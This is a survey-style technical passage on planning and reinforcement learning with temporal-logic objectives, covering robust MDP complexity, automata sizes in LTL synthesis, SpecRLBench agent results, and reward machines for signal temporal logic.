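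### When the probabilities are uncertain

A planner may know only that each transition distribution lies in some uncertainty set, for example because it estimated the probabilities from data. In a robust MDP, an adversary sees the agent's action and picks the worst distribution in the set for that state and action. The agent maximises the value it can guarantee.

For a fixed γ, discounted planning remains tractable. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that a form of policy iteration runs in strongly polynomial time if the uncertainty set limits how far each probability may move from its estimate. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) extends strongly polynomial planning to sets that limit the total movement.

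Planning may be harder with other sets. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a linear program of polynomial size for fixed γ, so planning still takes polynomial time. But it shows that a strongly polynomial algorithm for arbitrary sets defined by linear inequalities would yield one for all of linear programming, and whether one exists is a long-standing open problem. The implication holds even with one state, one action and γ = ½, because the adversary's choice of a distribution is itself a linear program.

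For omega-regular objectives, *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) translates the problem into a game between the agent and the adversary. The table gives some of the paper's results. The "threshold" columns are for deciding whether the agent can guarantee at least a given probability of meeting the objective. When the state is hidden from the agent, the adversary can still see it.

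| Objective | State visible, probability 1 | State visible, threshold | State hidden, probability 1 | State hidden, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay safe | polynomial | NP ∩ coNP | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Reach a goal | polynomial | NP ∩ coNP | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Visit infinitely often | polynomial | NP ∩ coNP | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Visit only finitely often | polynomial | NP ∩ coNP | undecidable | undecidable |
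| Any parity condition | NP ∩ coNP | NP ∩ coNP | undecidable | undecidable |

A problem in NP ∩ coNP has short, easily checked proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers. Such problems are probably not NP-complete, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the ones here, which involve an adversary. Ordinary MDPs have polynomial-time algorithms for every entry in the first two columns, so the adversary makes planning harder even when the agent can see everything.

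The input here is a robust MDP with a parity condition on its own states. An LTL formula must first be converted to an automaton, with the same growth in size as before. An ordinary POMDP is the special case in which every uncertainty set contains a single distribution, so the EXPTIME algorithms also apply to it. The undecidability results need separate proofs for ordinary POMDPs, like the one for reaching a goal.

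The table also assumes that the input lists every corner of every uncertainty set. A single set can have 184,756 corners if an action has only 20 possible next states and each probability may move by the same small amount.

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, avoid the list by working directly with the inequalities that define each uncertainty set. They start with the case where the agent's policy is fixed and only the adversary chooses. Let x(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, and f(s, s′) the expected number of moves from s to s′. The adversary's distribution at s is then f(s, s′)/x(s). Requiring this ratio to lie in the uncertainty set is not a linear condition, but multiplying the inequalities by x(s) makes them linear. The worst-case probability of staying safe can therefore be computed with a linear program. To extend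 this to parity conditions, they first find the end components in which the adversary can make the objective fail.

The algorithm chooses the agent's policy by policy iteration, but comparing one action at a time is not enough. Suppose the agent can stay in room A or go to room B, from which it always returns, and it must visit B infinitely often. If its current policy is to stay in A, both rooms have value 0, so going to B seems to gain nothing, even though an agent that always goes there succeeds with probability 1. The algorithm therefore also looks for groups of states where changing several actions at once would guarantee success. It always ends with exact values and optimal policies, and neither the agent nor the adversary needs memory beyond the current product state.

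## How often do the worst cases arise in practice?

The theorems about size concern the worst formula of each length, and the theorems about samples concern the worst environment. They don't establish how common such cases are. In the available tests, formulas rarely produce automata near the double-exponential limit, and agents trained on temporal formulas often do well.

### Automata for random formulas and games

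*On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* investigates which method is fastest for building the smallest deterministic automaton for an LTLf formula. In reactive synthesis, a program first builds this automaton and then uses it to solve a game against an opponent. Earlier work had found that building the automaton was the bottleneck.

The study compared two classical methods. Hopcroft's method builds a deterministic automaton and merges states that accept the same continuations. For this method, the study used MONA, a program that builds small automata for parts of the formula and combines them, merging states after each step.

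Brzozowski's method begins with the reversed formula, which is in PPLTL and so has an automaton of at most exponential size. The program builds that automaton, reverses its transitions, and makes the result deterministic by tracking the set of states the automaton could be in. This last step can cause a second exponential growth in size, so the study also tried a symbolic version that never lists the sets. It uses one Boolean variable for each state of the reversed automaton, so 1,000 variables can represent up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets.

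The benchmarks were 1,000 random conjunctions of LTLf formulas and three families of two-player games, two based on counters and one on Nim. Each run went all the way from formula to winning strategy, with limits of 1,000 seconds and 8 GB of memory.

MONA solved far more of the random formulas than either version of Brzozowski's method. On the games, the symbolic version solved only some small cases of Nim and none of the counter games. The explicit version also solved some of the smaller counter games.

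The sizes of the automata explain why. For many random formulas, the ordinary automaton and the reversed one had about the same number of states, and where the reversed one was smaller, the difference was far from exponential. If both have 1,000 states, 10 Boolean variables are enough to number the states of the ordinary automaton, while the symbolic version of Brzozowski's method uses 1,000 variables. In the counter games, the ordinary automaton was smaller than the reversed one, and it grew exponentially with the number of bits in the counter, not double-exponentially.

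The study concludes that double-exponential cases may be very rare, and that the theoretical advantage of PPLTL over LTLf may seldom appear in practice. The results are reasonable evidence about these benchmarks, but they are biased. The unsolved random cases ran out of memory, not time, and the comparison of sizes leaves out any formula whose automaton was too large to build.

The study gives less evidence on whether smaller automata speed up the whole process. MONA and the explicit version of Brzozowski's method produce the same minimal automaton, so the difference between them comes from how they build it. The symbolic version comes closer to testing an unminimised automaton, because its encoding keeps unreachable states. Ignoring those states while solving the game made the game's data structures much smaller, but working out which states were reachable took most of the running time.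 The study also cites two earlier papers in which synthesis with minimised automata often outperformed synthesis without them.

### What symbolic tools changed

The number of states can be a poor measure of how much memory an automaton uses. An explicit transition table has an entry for each combination of state and label set, and 20 labels give 1,048,576 sets. A semi-symbolic automaton, such as those MONA builds, lists its states explicitly but describes each transition by a Boolean condition, such as *goal* ∧ ¬*water*. A fully symbolic automaton also encodes its states in Boolean variables.

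A deterministic automaton that remembers which five-bit words have appeared needs at least 4,294,967,296 states, but a symbolic version needs only 32 variables to record those words and about eight more to track the word it is reading. The update rule is also simple, since it just switches on a word's variable when that word ends. An agent that follows this automaton while it learns has to store only about 40 bits.

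A planner may benefit much less, because it needs the values of all the product states. Those values may have no compact description even if the automaton does.

Newer tools also avoid building states they don't need. Lidell and Piterman report that a semi-symbolic construction won the LTLf track of the most recent synthesis competition, and that a tool using machine learning to guide its strategy search won the LTL track. The automaton states are formulas, as in Lidell and Piterman's own translations, so a program can construct them on demand.

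A competition shows which tool did best on the organisers' problems. It doesn't change the worst-case lower bounds.

### Short formulas with familiar patterns

The formulas that researchers use to train agents are mostly short and follow a few patterns. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) contains many examples, and some of their automata are small enough to work out by hand. For example, "visit ten letters in this order" has the form F(*a* ∧ F(*b* ∧ …)), and its automaton needs only 11 states, one for each number of letters visited so far, from zero to ten.

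Formulas that also forbid something can grow faster. Consider

¬*a* U (*b* ∧ (¬*c* U *d*))

This seems to mean "reach *b* without touching *a*, then reach *d* without touching *c*". If at most one letter holds at a time, the automaton needs five states, one more than the four this reading suggests (before *b*, after *b*, success and failure). An agent that touches *c* on the way to *d* can return to *b* and try again if it has not yet touched *a*, so the automaton has to track whether a second attempt is still possible.

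A four-stage version with eight different letters needs 17 states, and a k-stage version with all different letters needs 2ᵏ + 1 states. The number of states can therefore grow exponentially even for an ordinary pattern, but this causes little trouble when a task has only a few stages.

Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) measured another automaton size, for a counting task, in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*. The agent chooses a number n, must complete one errand n times and then another errand n times, and receives a reward of n. No finite automaton can express this task without a limit on n, so they capped n at 15 to include a learner that needs an automaton. The resulting automaton had 137 states, one for each of the 136 possible pairs of counts and one for failure.

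They call this a state-space explosion, but the number of states grows only with the square of the cap. CyclER, the learner that used the automaton, reached n = 2, so the cap of 15 did not limit it. Their own method replaces the automaton with a neural network trained to predict, from the history so far, whether the agent will go on to satisfy the objective. The policy receives the network's internal features as input. This method reached n = 9 in four of five training runs and n = 1 in the other.

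Brozovich and colleagues also tested the method on an LTL objective for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to keep visiting two landmarks, go to a third after every visit to a fourth, and avoid a fifth landmark and another robot. The method earned an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 and 0.057 for two learners that received the automaton's state, although it took longest to converge. A simple classifier recovered the automaton's state from the network's features with 99.6% accuracy, so the network had learned almost everything the automaton records. But nine automaton states are enough for this task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would cope with a large automaton.

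### Agents that follow unseen formulas

Most theorems about learning concern an agent that trains on one objective. The agents in SpecRLBench train on many random formulas and then have to follow new ones without further training. The benchmark has 19 environment variants in three groups. In the first, an agent moves around a grid of letters. In the second, simulated robots drive or walk among coloured regions. In the third, a robot arm must reach some regions and avoid others. The positions of letters and regions change from episode to episode.

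Guo and colleagues compared five published methods, training each for 15 million steps. The table shows the share of runs that satisfied the formula, first for the kinds of formula used in training and then for unseen kinds.

| Method | What guides the policy | Letters | Coloured regions | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The part of the formula still to be satisfied | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
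| GCRL-LTL | Subgoals chosen by a search heuristic | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | A learned summary of the automaton | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | A sequence of subgoals | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | The current subgoal only | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

GenZ-LTL, the most successful method, comes from the same research group as the benchmark.

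The unseen formulas are also longer, so the table doesn't separate the effect of length from that of unfamiliarity. Most methods took about twice as many steps in successful runs on these formulas. If the risk of failure per stage stayed the same, doubling the number of stages would square the success rate. For DeepLTL, squaring gives 69%, 71% and 96%, within one percentage point of the measured 70%, 71% and 95%, so greater length alone could account for its decline. For LTL2Action on the letter grid, squaring gives 35%, but the measured rate was 1%, so unfamiliarity must also lower its success rate. RAD-embeddings falls between the two, with a predicted 92% and a measured 75% on the robot arm.

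Guo and colleagues also lengthened the formulas from two letters in sequence to ten, and the success rates of LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL fell steadily. GenZ-LTL also did worse on longer formulas when they included letters to avoid. All the methods did worse when the robots were harder to control, when a camera replaced distance sensors, or when the regions moved.

Some of the failures are timeouts. An episode on the letter grid ends after 75 steps. On the unseen formulas there, DeepLTL broke a prohibition in 3% of runs and ran out of time in 27%. Some of the runs that timed out might still have succeeded under an LTL formula without a deadline.

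Prohibitions caused more trouble in tasks with no natural end. In one such task, the agent had to keep visiting five letters and never touch six others. GCRL-LTL touched a forbidden letter in 56% of runs, DeepLTL in 37% and GenZ-LTL in 3%. GenZ-LTL is the only one of these methods that treats prohibitions as separate constraints.

The reward may be part of the reason. Every method receives 1 for reaching a subgoal and −1 for entering a forbidden region, with γ = 0.998 in the environments with coloured regions. If a route saves 100 steps but has a probability v of ending in a forbidden region instead of at the subgoal, it has the higher discounted score whenever 1 − 2v exceeds 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82, so an agent guided by this score alone would accept a risk of up to 9%. Yang's gridworld had the same problem when the penalty for touching water was too small.

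### Deadlines that pile up

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measured quantities and real time, as in "whenever the robot leaves the target area, it must return within one second". Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai construct a reward machine for such objectives in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). The machine's rewards follow the same pattern as Bozkurt's earlier scheme with two discount factors, but the machine needs a different kind of memory.

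Each observation of the robot outside the target area starts a new clock, because the robot must return within a second of that observation. Observations can be any positive time apart, so the machine stores the clocks in a list instead of using a fixed set of states. Bozkurt and colleagues call the unbounded growth of this list "the main challenge" and believe it would be hard for any method to avoid without extra assumptions.

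In the example, most of the list is unnecessary. A single return to the target area meets every open deadline, so the agent only needs to remember the earliest one. If the agent instead had to respond exactly 30 steps after each request, it would need to remember every request from the last 30 steps. With one observation per step, this takes at most about 30 clocks, while a deterministic automaton needs roughly 2³⁰, or 1.07 billion, states. The list stores the same information far more compactly, but the policy still has to learn to use it.

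Bozkurt and colleagues give the list a fixed capacity. When it is full, the machine discards any new deadline and treats it as missed, so a policy that meets every deadline can lose reward because the list is too short. A policy that earns the maximum expected return of 1 still satisfies the objective with probability 1. But the user can't tell from a lower return whether the policy failed or the list overflowed.

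In their simulations, an agent had to move a measured quantity above 3 and then below −3, keep it between −6 and 6 throughout, and return it to the middle within 30 steps of each visit to either side. They report that their method learned faster and satisfied long-horizon objectives more often than methods that give the learner a history of past states.

### What a high success rate leaves open

A user can check in advance whether automaton size will be a problem for a particular formula by running a translator. If the translator produces an automaton with 17 states, it doesn't matter that other formulas need four billion. The user can't check in advance how many samples will be needed, because that depends on transition probabilities the user doesn't know.

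Even so, there is a good case for using temporal formulas in practice. Someone with a short task and a fast simulator can train an agent, test it and keep training until the results are good enough. The impossibility theorem for LTL doesn't imply that this approach will fail. The theorem doesn't apply at all to the finite tasks in SpecRLBench, because the step limit turns "eventually reach the goal" into "reach the goal within 75 steps" or a similar objective. Such objectives are finitary and therefore PAC-learnable.

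The success rates describe average performance in environments that researchers chose, and those environments contain few of the rare events on which the theorem depends. Suppose the coloured-region environment also had a floor panel that gave way with probability one in 100 million at each step, and that the agent could avoid by a detour. The probability that the learner would never see the panel give way in 15 million steps of training is at least 0.86. The probability that a test of 500 runs of 1,000 steps would miss it is at least 0.995. An agent that kept crossing the panel would eventually fall through, but it would almost certainly get the same test score as before.

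The time limit also matters for tasks meant to continue forever. In the coloured regions, GenZ-LTL broke a prohibition in about 4% of runs on the recurring tasks. If the risk per step stayed the same, about half of runs 17 times as long would include a violation, so the measured rate is weak evidence about whether GenZ-LTL would always obey the prohibitions.

Experiments can show how much data an unfamiliar environment might require only if researchers vary the probability of the decisive event, as Yang and colleagues did with their rare exits.
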